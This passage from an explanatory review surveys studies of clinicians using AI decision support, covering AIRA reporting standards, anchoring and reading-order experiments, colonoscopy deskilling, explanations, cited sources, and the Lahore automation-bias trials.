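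Radiologists write reports anyway, so this method should need few extra clicks and leave fewer gaps. But a report is harder to interpret than a status. If the AI marks a tiny nodule that the report doesn't mention, the radiologist may have judged it false, judged it unimportant or not noticed it. AIRA has separate statuses for the first two, but they help only if the radiologist uses them. AIRA also lets software fill in the statuses by comparing the AI's findings with the report, and statuses filled in this way have the same weakness as the registry.

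Assess-AI's main advantage is that it combines data from many hospitals. An AIRA record stays in the hospital's own archive, and the standard doesn't cover sending it to a manufacturer or regulator. Assess-AI's software replaces patient, scan and physician identifiers with codes before the data leaves the hospital, and it removes identifying details that it detects in the report. Only the hospital can link the codes back to the original identifiers.

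Each result includes the AI's software version and can include the patient's age, sex and race. With enough data, the registry could show that an update made a program worse, or that the program performs poorly for a group too small for one hospital to study. If disagreement rose at one hospital but not elsewhere, the cause would more likely be local, such as a new scanner.

Both methods rely on what the radiologist concluded, usually after she had seen the AI's answer. If that answer leads her to report a collapsed lung that isn't there, her final report will match the AI's and the registry won't show an error. Pooling reports from many hospitals wouldn't remove this bias.

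The 2024 specification doesn't support sending AI results to the registry as DICOM objects, so a hospital couldn't simply forward the objects AIRA creates.

### Testing and use in 2026

AIRA is still a trial standard. Manufacturers can build it into their products and may be able to test it at IHE's Connectathons, events where they check whether their systems work together. If testing succeeds, IHE will add AIRA to its main radiology framework. IHE intends to move AIRA's status codes into DICOM before publishing a final version, so products built now may need changes.

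*IHE AI Profiles for Radiology and Integration into Radiology Reports* (Kämmerer, 2026) describes a planned workflow that combines AIRA with six other IHE standards, which cover tasks such as requesting an AI analysis, storing its results and connecting them to the report. Kämmerer works for VISUS Health IT, and the March 2026 presentation gives no test results or numbers of hospitals. It is evidence of industry interest in AIRA, but it doesn't show that radiologists use the standard.

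Cost could slow adoption, because a hospital needs an archive, viewing software and assessment software that all support the standard. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Research Reveals Gaps in Oversight of Artificial Intelligence for Radiology* (2025) summarises a survey in which both users and non-users of AI most often named high costs and the need for a return on investment as barriers. The survey dates from 2022 or earlier, but the same barriers may apply to AIRA, because it mostly offers better information, which rarely brings in money directly.

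Published studies rarely report overrides. *Performance of predictive AI-based clinical decision support systems across clinical domains* reviews 50 studies, of which only four reported how often clinicians overrode alerts, with rates from 12% to 38%. Most of the 50 tested AI on past data, so often no clinicians were involved who could override it.

In November 2026, Yesil (2026) made a stronger claim in *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight*, writing that a review of 12 studies found none that reported a formal mechanism for continuing clinician oversight after launch. The article doesn't name the review, so readers can't check which systems it covered or what it counted as formal. Even if the count is right, a hospital may have oversight that a study didn't report. The claim is too poorly sourced to support the article's conclusion that oversight "vanishes" once software goes live.

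## Whether to read the case before seeing the AI's answer

Neither AIRA's records nor the Assess-AI registry can show what a radiologist would have concluded without the AI. Having radiologists read the case before seeing the AI's answer would supply that information, and many researchers also expect it to help clinicians catch the AI's errors. According to *The Future of Breast Cancer Diagnosis in Japan with AI and Ultrasonography*, many approved AI products for medical images already use a similar procedure, in which the radiologist reads the images without AI and then again with it.

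### Anchoring

*Anchoring* is the tendency to give too much weight to the first piece of information one receives. People adjust their judgment as they learn more, but usually not far enough. A physician who sees the label "abnormal" before listening to a patient's heart may mistake a faint noise for a murmur.

When the answer is a number, researchers can measure how far advice moves someone:

weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

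Suppose a pathologist estimates that 30% of the cells in a tissue sample are cancerous, sees the AI's estimate of 50%, and settles on 40%. She moved 10 of the 20 percentage points toward the AI's estimate, so the weight is 0.5. A weight of 0 would mean she ignored the AI, and a weight of 1 would mean she adopted its answer.

Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 pathology experts to make estimates of this kind for 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimate. The AI's estimate influenced the expert's second estimate almost as much as the expert's own first estimate did, and the AI's influence grew under time pressure. In about 7% of consultations, wrong AI advice led an expert to abandon a correct estimate.

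Moving toward the AI's answer can be reasonable. If the expert and the AI are equally accurate and make unrelated errors, the midpoint between their answers is a sensible estimate. The AI also improved the experts' performance overall. Anchoring does harm when a clinician gives the AI more weight than its accuracy justifies.

An early answer can also change how closely a clinician looks. *If I Had All the Time in the World* (Bach, Nørgaard and colleagues, 2023) is a study of ophthalmologists in Aalborg, Denmark, who check retinal photographs of people with diabetes. Their AI system labels each photograph green, yellow or red according to how many lesions it detects. When all of a patient's photographs were green, the doctors spent about 5 seconds on each instead of 15. But the system detects only two signs of diabetic eye disease, and one doctor recalled a green label on a photograph that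 showed a large tumour.

A doctor who reads the case first does so without a green label prompting her to hurry, and she then has her own answer to compare with the AI's. But she may anchor on her own answer, which would lead her to reject more of the AI's wrong labels and also more of its right ones.

### The Marburg heart-sound experiment

Schlicker and colleagues tested whether judging a case before seeing the AI's answer helps when the AI starts to fail. Their 48 participants each classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal, using headphones and a visual display of the sound. The researchers told them that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation.

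Half of the participants saw the AI's label before each recording. The other half listened, gave an answer and rated their confidence in it. They then saw the label, could replay the recording, and answered again.

The researchers had chosen the labels themselves to control the errors. The recordings came in four blocks of ten, in which nine, six, five and none of the labels were right. In the last block, the display also showed a different recording from the one in the headphones, as a further clue that something was wrong.

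Team accuracy fell from 81.5% in the first block to 58.3% in the last. Answering before seeing the AI's label did not improve accuracy overall. In the last block, participants who answered first scored 52.1% and those who saw the label first scored 64.6%, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted.

The effect of reading order differed significantly between blocks (*p* = 0.037), but the gap in the last block is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly −2 to 27 percentage points, calculated from the published standard deviations. The experiment is therefore fairly good evidence that answering first did little to protect these participants from a failing AI, but much weaker evidence that it made them perform worse.

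#### The first and last blocks in the formula

In the first block, the AI was right 90% of the time. With *s* for the share of right labels that participants accepted and *r* for the share of wrong labels that they overrode, team accuracy was

0.9·*s* + 0.1·*r* = 0.815

This equation only sets limits on the two values. If participants caught every wrong label, *s* was about 0.79, and if they caught none, it was about 0.91, so they must have rejected between about 9% and 21% of the right labels. They would have been 90% accurate if they had accepted every label.

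In the last block, the AI was always wrong, so the first term is zero and team accuracy equals *r*. Participants overrode 58.3% of the wrong labels. Accepting every label would have scored zero and guessing about 50%, close to the score of the participants who answered first.

Deference doesn't explain all of the remaining errors, since some participants would have misjudged the recordings anyway. The answers participants gave before seeing the AI's label help separate the two causes. The accuracy of these first answers did not fall significantly over the four blocks, but from the second block onward, team accuracy was lower than theirs. Every AI label in the last block was wrong, so any participant who switched to the AI's label there gave up a correct answer she had already given.

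From the second block onward, participants did better than the AI but worse than they would have without it, so their check met one of the two standards that Schlicker and colleagues propose and failed the other.

### Noticing that an AI is failing

After the experiment, only six of the 48 participants (12.5%) mentioned unprompted that the AI had become less reliable. When asked directly whether the system had changed, 18 (37.5%) reported a decline. Answering first didn't help here either. Three people in each group mentioned the decline unprompted, and when asked, eight of those who had answered first reported it, compared with ten of the others.

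Some arithmetic shows why this is hard. Suppose a physician is right about 75% of recordings on her own, and her mistakes are unrelated to the AI's. She disagrees with the AI whenever exactly one of them is wrong. When the AI is 90% accurate, that happens in

0.9 × 0.25 + 0.1 × 0.75 = 30% of cases

The expected rate of disagreement rises to 45% when the AI's accuracy is 60%, to 50% when its accuracy is 50%, and to 75% when it is always wrong. In blocks of ten recordings, she would expect about three disagreements in the first block and five in the third, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Seven or eight in the last block should make her more suspicious. Even then, she can't tell from the disagreements whether she or the AI is wrong, and she has read that the AI is 96% accurate.

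Schlicker and colleagues suggest that participants doubted themselves before they doubted the AI. Among those who answered before seeing the AI's answer, confidence in their first answer was significantly lower by the third block, although their accuracy had not declined. Trust in the AI was not significantly lower until the fourth block.

This is plausible, but the difference in timing is weak evidence for it. Across both groups, participants' average confidence after seeing the AI's label fell from 3.39 to 3.04 on a five-point scale between the first and last blocks, and trust fell about as much, from 3.40 to 3.03. Trust ratings varied far more from person to person, and participants gave them only twice per block, whereas they rated their confidence for every recording. A fall in trust would therefore probably take longer to reach statistical significance even if the two declined together.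 Schlicker and colleagues call their interpretation tentative.

The experiment has other limits:

- Eighteen participants were final-year medical students, and only 11 were experienced physicians. Experience did not affect the results, but a group this small could hide a moderate effect.
- The blocks always came in the same order, so tiredness or practice may have contributed to the changes.
- The failure was abrupt and total. Real faults are often subtler or come and go, which would make them harder to notice. On the other hand, a physician in a clinic can examine the patient and has more than 40 cases in which to learn how the AI behaves.
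- The mismatched display arrived at the same time as the last fall in accuracy, so nobody can separate their effects.

A hospital can notice a failure that an individual physician can't. If its physicians recorded independent answers for 1,000 heart sounds a month, a rise in disagreement with the AI from 30% to 45% would mean 150 extra disagreements, far more than chance would produce. Schlicker and colleagues also think that hospitals and developers may be better placed than busy physicians to detect malfunctions. Independent answers could be worth collecting, perhaps for a sample of cases, even if they don't improve physicians' decisions about individual patients.

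### Other experiments on reading order

*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) compared the two reading orders among 19 veterinary radiologists. Each radiologist checked 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings, such as signs of disease in the heart or lungs. Eleven saw the AI's results along with the X-ray. The other eight had to give a provisional answer for every finding before they could see the AI's results.

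The radiologists who answered before seeing the AI's flags reported 65% of the findings it flagged, compared with 71% for those who saw the flags immediately. The gap came mostly from findings that weren't urgent. For critical ones, the figures were 65% and 67%.

The paper also reports accuracy separately for when the AI was right and when it was wrong, which correspond to *s* and *r*. The table covers the findings that experts were least likely to disagree on, so their correct answers are the most certain.

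| | Saw the AI's result at once | Answered first |
|---|---|---|
| AI right (*s*) | 96% | 94% |
| AI wrong (*r*) | 62% | 66% |

Answering first made these radiologists slightly more independent, for better and for worse. Seeing the AI's result at once gives higher team accuracy when

0.02·*a* > 0.04·(1 − *a*)

that is, when the AI's accuracy *a* is above about 67%. The AI in the study was right 94% of the time across all findings, so anchoring on it should have helped a little. It did, with team accuracy at 91% for those who saw the result at once and 90% for those who answered first. With so few radiologists, all these differences could be due to chance, and the 67% threshold is only a rough illustration.

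Those who answered first hardly used the AI. They changed 70 of their 10,560 answers, which was about 5% of the answers that differed from the AI's. They rated the AI useful for 17% of the X-rays, compared with 36% in the other group. The AI was more accurate than these experts, so a workflow that leads them to ignore it is hard to call a safeguard.

*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) tested reading order on a broader task. Seventy US physicians, nearly all in internal medicine, worked through up to six written cases in an hour. For each case, they listed possible diagnoses with the evidence for and against them, chose a final diagnosis and proposed next steps. The AI was a version of the language model GPT-4 instructed to compare its reasoning with the physician's and criticise both.

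Physicians who consulted the AI first scored 85% on average. Those who answered first scored 75% on their own and 82% after seeing the AI's analysis. The overall difference between 85% and 82% was not significant, but the trial was only large enough to reliably detect a gap of about 10 points. On the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to a patient, physicians who saw the AI first did 8.9 points better (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 16).

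| | Schlicker and colleagues, last block | Fogliato and colleagues | Everett and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Heart sounds | X-rays of dogs | Written cases |
| AI alone | 0% | 94% | 87% |
| Saw the AI's answer first | 64.6% | 91% | 85% |
| Answered first | 52.1% | 90% | 82% |

Scores can't be compared across columns because Everett and colleagues graded whole answers with a points system, but answering first never produced the higher score.

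### Why the findings conflict

In two of these experiments, the AI was more accurate than the clinicians, so deferring to it usually helped. The results conflict mainly on cases where the AI was wrong. Answering first seems to have made the veterinary radiologists a little better at resisting wrong results, while the Marburg participants who answered first resisted fewer of them in the last block. *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice* tested the two orders outside medicine, with trainee teachers, and its finding agrees with the radiologists' results.

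The effort of changing an answer may explain part of the conflict. The Marburg participants had one yes-or-no question, and the software made them answer it again after showing the AI's label. The radiologists had assessed 33 findings and could move on without revising any. Having to answer again might prompt people to reconsider, and in Marburg's last block, switching to the AI's answer could only do harm.

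Expertise may matter too, because an independent answer probably offers more protection when the person who gave it has good reason to believe it. The veterinary radiologists had a median of nine years' experience and were doing their daily job. The Marburg participants rated their own skill at interpreting heart sounds at 3 out of 5 on average, and nearly half had no professional experience. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for bulging arteries in brain scans. False AI marks cut the share of scans rated as unremarkable from 63.3% to 23.3% among inexperienced readers, but the share stayed at 63.3% among very experienced readers.

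The kind of decision the clinician records first also matters. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* describes a simulation in which residents classified mammograms and chose what to do next. When the AI's risk estimate was wrong, residents who had classified the mammogram correctly still changed their plan to follow the AI in 19.4% of cases. Similarly, the residents who read false ECG reports in the 2009 study changed their treatment but not their interpretation. Recording only a classification first may therefore not protect the treatment decision from the AI's errors.

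A chatbot can also anchor on the clinician's answer. In Everett and colleagues' trial, physicians who answered first pasted their answers into the chat along with the case. Although the model was told to disregard those answers, in a sample of 58 cases its supposedly independent list included all three of the physician's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when the physician had answered first, compared with 3% when the AI had. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) reports in its title that such influence can make the AI's recommendations better or worse.

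An AI's agreement with a physician is poor evidence that she is right if the AI was given her answer first. Software can avoid this by sending the AI only the case, storing its analysis, and comparing the two answers afterward. The problem doesn't arise when an AI classifies a heart sound or an X-ray without receiving the clinician's opinion.

### Objections from the people who would do it

Bach and colleagues showed six ophthalmologists a prototype that hid the AI's colours until the doctor had entered an assessment. A doctor who reported an abnormality also had to explain it. If the doctor found nothing but the AI had marked something, the software showed the AI's finding.

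They objected mainly to the extra time it would take. Patient numbers keep rising, and doctors who relied on the green labels would have to study every photograph again. One said that with unlimited time "this would be the optimal way to do it". At the speeds Bach and colleagues observed, a doctor takes about 50 seconds to review a patient with ten green photographs using the labels, and would take about 150 without them.

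The experiments don't show clearly how much time reading first adds. The veterinary radiologists averaged about 190 seconds per X-ray in either order. Everett and colleagues found that answering first took 57 seconds longer per case, a difference that was not statistically significant. After they removed six participants who had not followed the instructions, the difference was 92 seconds and statistically significant. *Impact of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on Radiologist Performance* (Singh, Gunda and colleagues, 2026), a review of lung-nodule studies, estimated that adding an AI after an unaided reading lengthened the reading by 78 seconds, but the confidence interval ran from 58 seconds shorter to 213 seconds longer. Reading first probably adds the most time where doctors now use the AI to skim normal cases, because they would lose the time that skimming saves.

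The ophthalmologists were used to checking the AI's marks, but with the prototype, one said, "the program is the one fact-checking me". She and two others liked the idea, and she thought it could catch what she missed when tired. Two colleagues were more sceptical because they didn't trust this AI, and one of them compared it to a janitor lecturing an executive. Three of the six doubted that their diagnoses could become any more accurate. The study couldn't test this because it collected opinions and didn't measure accuracy.

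Bach and colleagues suggest using such steps periodically. One of the ophthalmologists also raised this idea, as a way to keep thinking for himself. Periodic use would take less time and still give the hospital some independent answers, but it would not help a patient whose photographs the doctor skims on a day when the steps aren't used.

### Whether reading first preserves skill

Although the accuracy results for independent reading are disappointing, Schlicker and colleagues note that making physicians assess cases themselves may help preserve their skills, which could justify the extra time even if team accuracy stays the same. The German kidney specialists also worried about the skills of young colleagues who rely on AI.

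The best-known evidence that AI can erode doctors' skill comes from colonoscopy, a camera examination of the bowel. Doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and remove them. The *adenoma detection rate* is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, used records from four Polish centres that in late 2021 introduced an AI system for marking growths on the video. The centres then used the system on some days and switched it off on others. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the system was introduced with those done without AI in the three months after. All 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

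The detection rate without AI fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648), a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The drop remained after adjusting for patients' age and sex. Budzyń and Romańczyk said it "points to a genuine change in behavior", The Hospitalist reported. They suspect that doctors who get used to AI become less motivated and focused when it is off.

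There are good reasons for caution:

- Nobody randomly assigned doctors to work with AI or without it, so anything else that changed that winter could have affected the rate. The number of examinations nearly doubled, from 795 to 1,382 including those with AI, because Poland suspended its bowel-cancer screening programme and the centres took more patients from their waiting lists. Busier doctors may look less carefully, and the new patients may have had fewer adenomas.
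- On days with AI, the detection rate was 25.3%, which is also below the earlier 28.4%. Loss of skill could explain this if the AI only partly made up for it, but so could a change in the patients.
- The rate fell by 15.1 points among the five female doctors and by 2.9 among the 14 male ones. A few people may account for much of the average.
- The two centres with the highest rates at the start saw the largest falls, which can happen by chance when an unusually good period ends.
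- The number of advanced adenomas per examination, the ones of most concern, hardly changed (0.062 before and 0.063 after).

In Science Media Centre España's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI who did not co-author the study, also warns against concluding that AI alone caused the decline. *Augmentation or erosion?*, the review that described the mammogram experiment, found direct evidence of lost skill only in the study Osmani discusses.

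A later Norwegian trial found no clear loss of skill. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI. They counted examinations with at least one polyp of 5 mm or more, a measure that doesn't require a laboratory to confirm the type of growth.

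| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced doctors (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Less experienced doctors (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The AI raised detection among the less experienced doctors while it was on. Neither group's detection rate after the AI was turned off differed significantly from its rate before, though the researchers did not adjust this comparison for differences between patients. The data do not rule out a lasting fall of up to about five percentage points among experienced doctors. The less experienced doctors would normally have improved over the roughly year and a half between the first and last phases, which could hide a small loss.

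Both studies may be right. The Polish doctors were switching between days with and without AI, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any decline may fade once doctors stop using AI. That would make it more like a lapse in attention than a loss of ability, though it would still matter to a patient examined on a day when the software is down.

Neither study tested whether independent reading prevents the decline. This would be hard to test in colonoscopy, because the AI marks growths on live video and a doctor can't easily complete the examination first and then repeat it with AI. Radiology would be more suitable. Researchers could randomly assign radiologists to read each scan before seeing the AI's marks or to see the marks immediately, then test both groups on scans without AI after several months.

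## Evidence and warnings shown beside the AI's answer

Changing the reading order doesn't give a physician any more evidence about whether the AI is right. If she disagrees with the label "pneumonia", she still has to work out which of them is wrong, and many clinicians have asked for more to go on than a label. Researchers have tested three kinds of aid:

- **Examples** are other patients' images with the same label. They let her check whether this patient's image looks like the disease that the AI named.
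- **Explanations** are reasons for the label, such as a highlighted area, a paragraph of text or a cited source. She can check each reason against the scan, the record or the source. She can't check whether those reasons actually produced the label, because a program can generate a convincing account that doesn't match its own calculation.
- **Warning signals** are estimates of how likely the answer is to be wrong, such as a percentage or a coloured light. They give her nothing to verify about the patient, but they can help her decide which answers to examine closely.

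### Examples to compare

Suppose a program labels a chest X-ray "pneumothorax", a collapsed lung. In *two-factor retrieval*, the screen also shows four X-rays in which physicians have confirmed a pneumothorax, and the physician judges whether her patient's image matches them. The name refers to the two steps the method depends on, which are the software finding suitable images and the physician recognising a match or a mismatch.

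Solomon, Jalilian and colleagues (2024), in *2-Factor Retrieval for Improved Human-AI Decision Making in Radiology*, tested this on 69 physicians. Twenty-five were radiologists, and the others worked in anaesthesiology, internal medicine, emergency medicine or surgery. Each diagnosed 12 chest X-rays by choosing from 14 options. They saw three X-rays with no AI, three with the AI's diagnosis alone, three with the diagnosis and an optional heat map of the areas that contributed most to it, and three with the diagnosis and four examples. The researchers chose the images so that the AI was right about two thirds of them.

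| Display | Physicians' accuracy when the AI was right | Physicians' accuracy when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 45% | 24% |
| Diagnosis alone | 64% | 27% |
| Diagnosis and heat map | 65% | 25% |
| Diagnosis and examples | 69% | 27% |

Most of the improvement came from the diagnosis itself. The examples added five points when the AI was right, but chance could easily explain that difference, because the 95% confidence intervals extend about 12 points either side of each figure in that column. The examples added nothing when the AI was wrong.

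On the X-rays that the AI got wrong (last column), physicians who saw no AI diagnosis were right only 24% of the time, so the images were hard and the wrong labels did not lower accuracy. Solomon and colleagues conclude that physicians fell back on their own expertise when the AI was wrong. That may be so, but accuracy had little room to fall, and a physician who switched from one wrong diagnosis to the AI's wrong diagnosis would have scored the same.

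The examples showed only the diagnosis the AI had chosen, which may explain why they didn't help with its errors. If the AI mistakes an enlarged heart for fluid around the lung, the physician sees four typical cases of fluid. Even if she notices the mismatch, she has to find the right diagnosis among the other 13 options without help. Examples of the second most likely diagnosis might make that easier, but the experiment didn't test them.

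Solomon and colleagues report that the examples particularly helped radiologists and physicians with low confidence. When the AI was right, radiologists answered about 65% of cases correctly with examples, 60% with the diagnosis alone and 50% with the heat map. But the 25 radiologists gave only about 50 answers per display when the AI was right, so the gap between 65% and 60% is two or three answers. Among non-radiologists, examples and heat maps gave similar results.

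Physicians' low-confidence answers were right about 30% of the time with examples, 15% with the diagnosis alone and 10% with the heat map. However, physicians rated their confidence after seeing the display, so the low-confidence answers may come from harder X-rays under one display than under another. Physicians with up to ten years' experience scored slightly higher with examples than more experienced physicians did (about 70% against 65% when the AI was right), but that comparison doesn't measure how much the examples helped each group.

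### Explanations to read

The format of a language model's written explanation can affect how physicians use its answer. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, 101 US radiologists each diagnosed 20 published cases. Each case had a short description and one or two CT or MRI images, and the radiologists typed their diagnoses instead of choosing from a list.

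The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. One group of 24 worked without AI. The others saw output from the language model GPT-4 in one of three formats: a plain answer with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses with a short justification for each, or a single diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

| Format | Radiologists | GPT-4's own accuracy | Change in radiologists' accuracy compared with no AI | Followed a right diagnosis | Followed a wrong diagnosis |
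|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain answer | 24 | 75% | +5.0 points | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| Ranked list | 30 | 65% (first diagnosis) | +2.5 points | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Step by step | 23 | 80% | +12.2 points | 91–94% | 30% |

The last two columns show ranges because the researchers separated answers with a correct explanation from those with an incorrect one. Only the 12.2-point gain was statistically significant (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 19.2). Step-by-step reasoning also beat the plain answer by 7.2 points (0.3 to 14.2) and the ranked list by 9.7 (3.2 to 16.3).

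The researchers think the step-by-step reasoning helped radiologists judge when to override GPT-4. The last column supports this only when the reasoning is compared with the ranked list. Radiologists followed wrong diagnoses about as often with the reasoning as with a plain answer. They also followed right diagnoses slightly more often when the reasoning contained errors (94.0%) than when it was correct (90.8%), which would be surprising if they were using the reasoning to test the diagnosis.

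Some of the gain came from better answers by GPT-4, which was right on one more case in 20 when asked to reason step by step. About nine in ten radiologists follow a correct diagnosis, so the extra case could account for up to 4.5 of the 7.2 points.

The researchers tried to remove this advantage in two ways. When they adjusted for whether each diagnosis and explanation was correct, step-by-step reasoning still did better than the plain answer. When they used only cases in which all three formats were right or all three were wrong, step-by-step reasoning had no significant effect: radiologists scored 94.0% with it, 89.6% with the plain answer and 95.8% with the ranked list. The second analysis leaves out the cases where the formats differed most, so it may miss a real benefit. Still, the experiment is stronger evidence that step-by-step output improves the final diagnosis than that it helps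 radiologists check the AI's answer.

The ranked list is more worrying because radiologists who saw it usually followed GPT-4's first diagnosis even when it was wrong. In three of the seven cases where the first diagnosis was wrong, the right one was second on the list. The researchers suggest that a list of five looks complete and discourages physicians from considering other possibilities. This could explain errors when the right diagnosis was missing from the list, but not errors when it was second, which the ranking itself may have caused.

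The version of GPT-4 dated from early 2024, and newer models should make fewer mistakes. The researchers think a ranked list might suit a more accurate model.

#### Text and heat maps

Written explanations can do more harm when readers are less specialised. In *Fool Me Once?*, Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024) asked 85 doctors and medical students to assess 80 chest X-rays each. For each image, an AI suggested one finding, and the participant said whether it was absent, possibly present or definitely present. The AI was right 70% of the time. Each participant saw 20 images with no explanation, 20 with a heat map, 20 with a written explanation and 20 with both.

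Across all images, accuracy did not differ significantly between the four displays. But when the AI was wrong, participants were 6.2 points less accurate with text alone than with a heat map, and 7.3 points less accurate than with both. The text made them more likely to agree with a wrong suggestion.

Three radiologists had also rated how much correct information each explanation contained. A wrong suggestion was most persuasive when the text around it was mostly accurate. For example, a paragraph might correctly describe a shadow in the lower lung but attribute it to the wrong disease. In such cases, participants were 10.1% more likely to agree with the AI than when they saw no explanation.

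Explanations helped when the AI's correct suggestions came with good explanations and its wrong ones with poor explanations. In those cases, text and a heat map together raised accuracy by 6.3 points compared with no explanation. When the quality of the explanation didn't match the AI's correctness, a heat map alone lowered accuracy by 4.9 points. Explanations can therefore help clinicians check the AI's suggestions if the AI explains its errors badly, but a more fluent model might explain its errors well.

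Participants liked the text most and the heat map least. They thought the AI with heat maps was 17% less accurate than the one with text, although the same program made the suggestions for both. They also took longer to assess each image when shown text and a heat map together, at 43 seconds compared with 36 with no explanation.

Heat maps don't reliably protect physicians from misleading AI recommendations. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a randomised experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the effect.

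#### Cited sources

A citation seems easier to check than a chain of reasoning because the physician can read the source. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, tested this with 46 physicians in dermatology. The physicians each answered 16 multiple-choice questions alone. For each question, they then saw the AI's answer with passages from guidelines and a textbook, judged whether each passage supported that answer, and could change their own answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

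The next table covers only the cases where either the physician's first answer or the AI's was right, but not both.

| | No passage judged supportive | At least one judged supportive |
|---|---|---|
| AI right: physician switched to its answer | 17 of 50 (34%) | 93 of 121 (77%) |
| AI wrong: physician kept her right answer | 23 of 25 (92%) | 8 of 23 (35%) |

Physicians who thought a passage supported the AI's answer were much more likely to accept it, whether the answer was right or wrong. Chanda and colleagues point out that a passage can be about the right disease or drug without containing the fact needed to answer the question.

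The physicians' judgments were still useful. On questions that three physicians rated, the AI was right 92.9% of the time when a majority found at least one supportive passage, and 65.8% of the time otherwise. But a lack of support was a weaker reason to reject the AI than the physicians assumed. In the 75 disagreements in the first column, the physicians ended up with the right answer 40 times, but would have been right 50 times if they had always accepted the AI's answer.

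The study can't show that citations caused the deference. Physicians judged the passages after seeing the AI's answer, so those who already found the answer convincing may have been more likely to see support for it. Also, no group saw the answer without citations, and the 35% figure comes from only 23 decisions.

Physicians in another study also reacted strongly to flaws they noticed. In *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making*, three physicians rejected an AI's reasoning in 50 cases and did not rank its final answer first in 49 of them. When they preferred its reasoning, they ranked its answer first only 58% of the time. An obvious flaw in an explanation may therefore be a good warning, but wrong answers are harder to catch when their explanations look sound.

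### The first Lahore trial

Training physicians to evaluate AI output might help them notice such errors. Researchers at Lahore University of Management Sciences in Pakistan tested physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on language models, which taught them to evaluate the models' answers critically. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports the results from the summer of 2025.

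Forty-four physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could use conventional resources and, if they chose, recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half of the physicians received unmodified recommendations for all six cases. For the other half, the researchers inserted subtle but clinically important errors into three of the recommendations. According to *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, ClinicalTrials.Veeva's copy of the trial's registration, trained doctors should have been able to identify these errors.

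Reviewers scored each physician's diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps, without knowing which group the physician was in. Physicians with unmodified advice averaged 84.9%, and those with some wrong advice averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7).

This average includes the three cases in which both groups had the same advice. If the errors affected only the other three, they lowered scores on those cases by about 28 points. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT. The rest can't have been misled by it, so the effect on those who read the wrong advice was probably even larger.

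#### Would wrong advice from a person do the same?

The Lahore researchers attribute the lower scores to automation bias. Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu object that the trial shows the effect of wrong information, which might mislead physicians whatever its source. A plausible but mistaken note from a senior colleague might also lead a physician to the wrong diagnosis.

The objection is sound because both groups received advice from ChatGPT and only its correctness differed, so the trial can't show whether physicians would have been more sceptical of advice from a person. A wrong final answer also doesn't prove automation bias, since a physician may have examined the advice carefully and still missed a subtle error.

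To settle the question, researchers would need to give other physicians exactly the same right and wrong recommendations but attribute them to a human expert. The part of the effect that is specific to machines would be

(score with right advice − score with wrong advice, when the source is "ChatGPT")

minus

(score with right advice − score with wrong advice, when the source is "a human expert").

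If wrong advice lowers scores by 14 points whether it is labeled as coming from an AI or an "expert," the label has no effect and the objection is correct. If it lowers scores by 14 points under the AI label but only 6 under the "expert" label, the other 8 points are due to physicians' belief that a machine wrote the advice.

AuntMinnieEurope's *AI advice on x-rays improves interpretation among nonexperts* describes an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which physicians received X-ray advice that the researchers attributed either to an AI or to a human expert. The physicians rated the advice attributed to the AI more highly.

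Testing a group with no advice would show whether the wrong recommendations did net harm. If physicians without ChatGPT also scored about 73%, the wrong recommendations would have done no net harm, and the gap would reflect the help physicians got from the right ones. If they scored 85%, the wrong recommendations would have made physicians perform worse than they did alone.

Whether a physician defers to machines in particular or to any confident source makes little difference to the patient, but it matters more when choosing how to correct the problem. Telling physicians how often the AI is wrong could help if they trust machines too much. If they can't recognise the error, they need better evidence about the case.

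### A traffic light for wrong advice

The second Lahore trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026), tested a warning signal. Its 72 physicians, who had AI training, each received six written cases and optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, with deliberate errors in three of the six recommendations. Half saw only the advice. The other half also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests, and a numeric rating and coloured light for each recommendation.

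ClinicalTrials.Veeva describes how the planned system chose the colour:

1. Three language models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1) each rate their confidence in the recommendation.
2. The software averages the three ratings.
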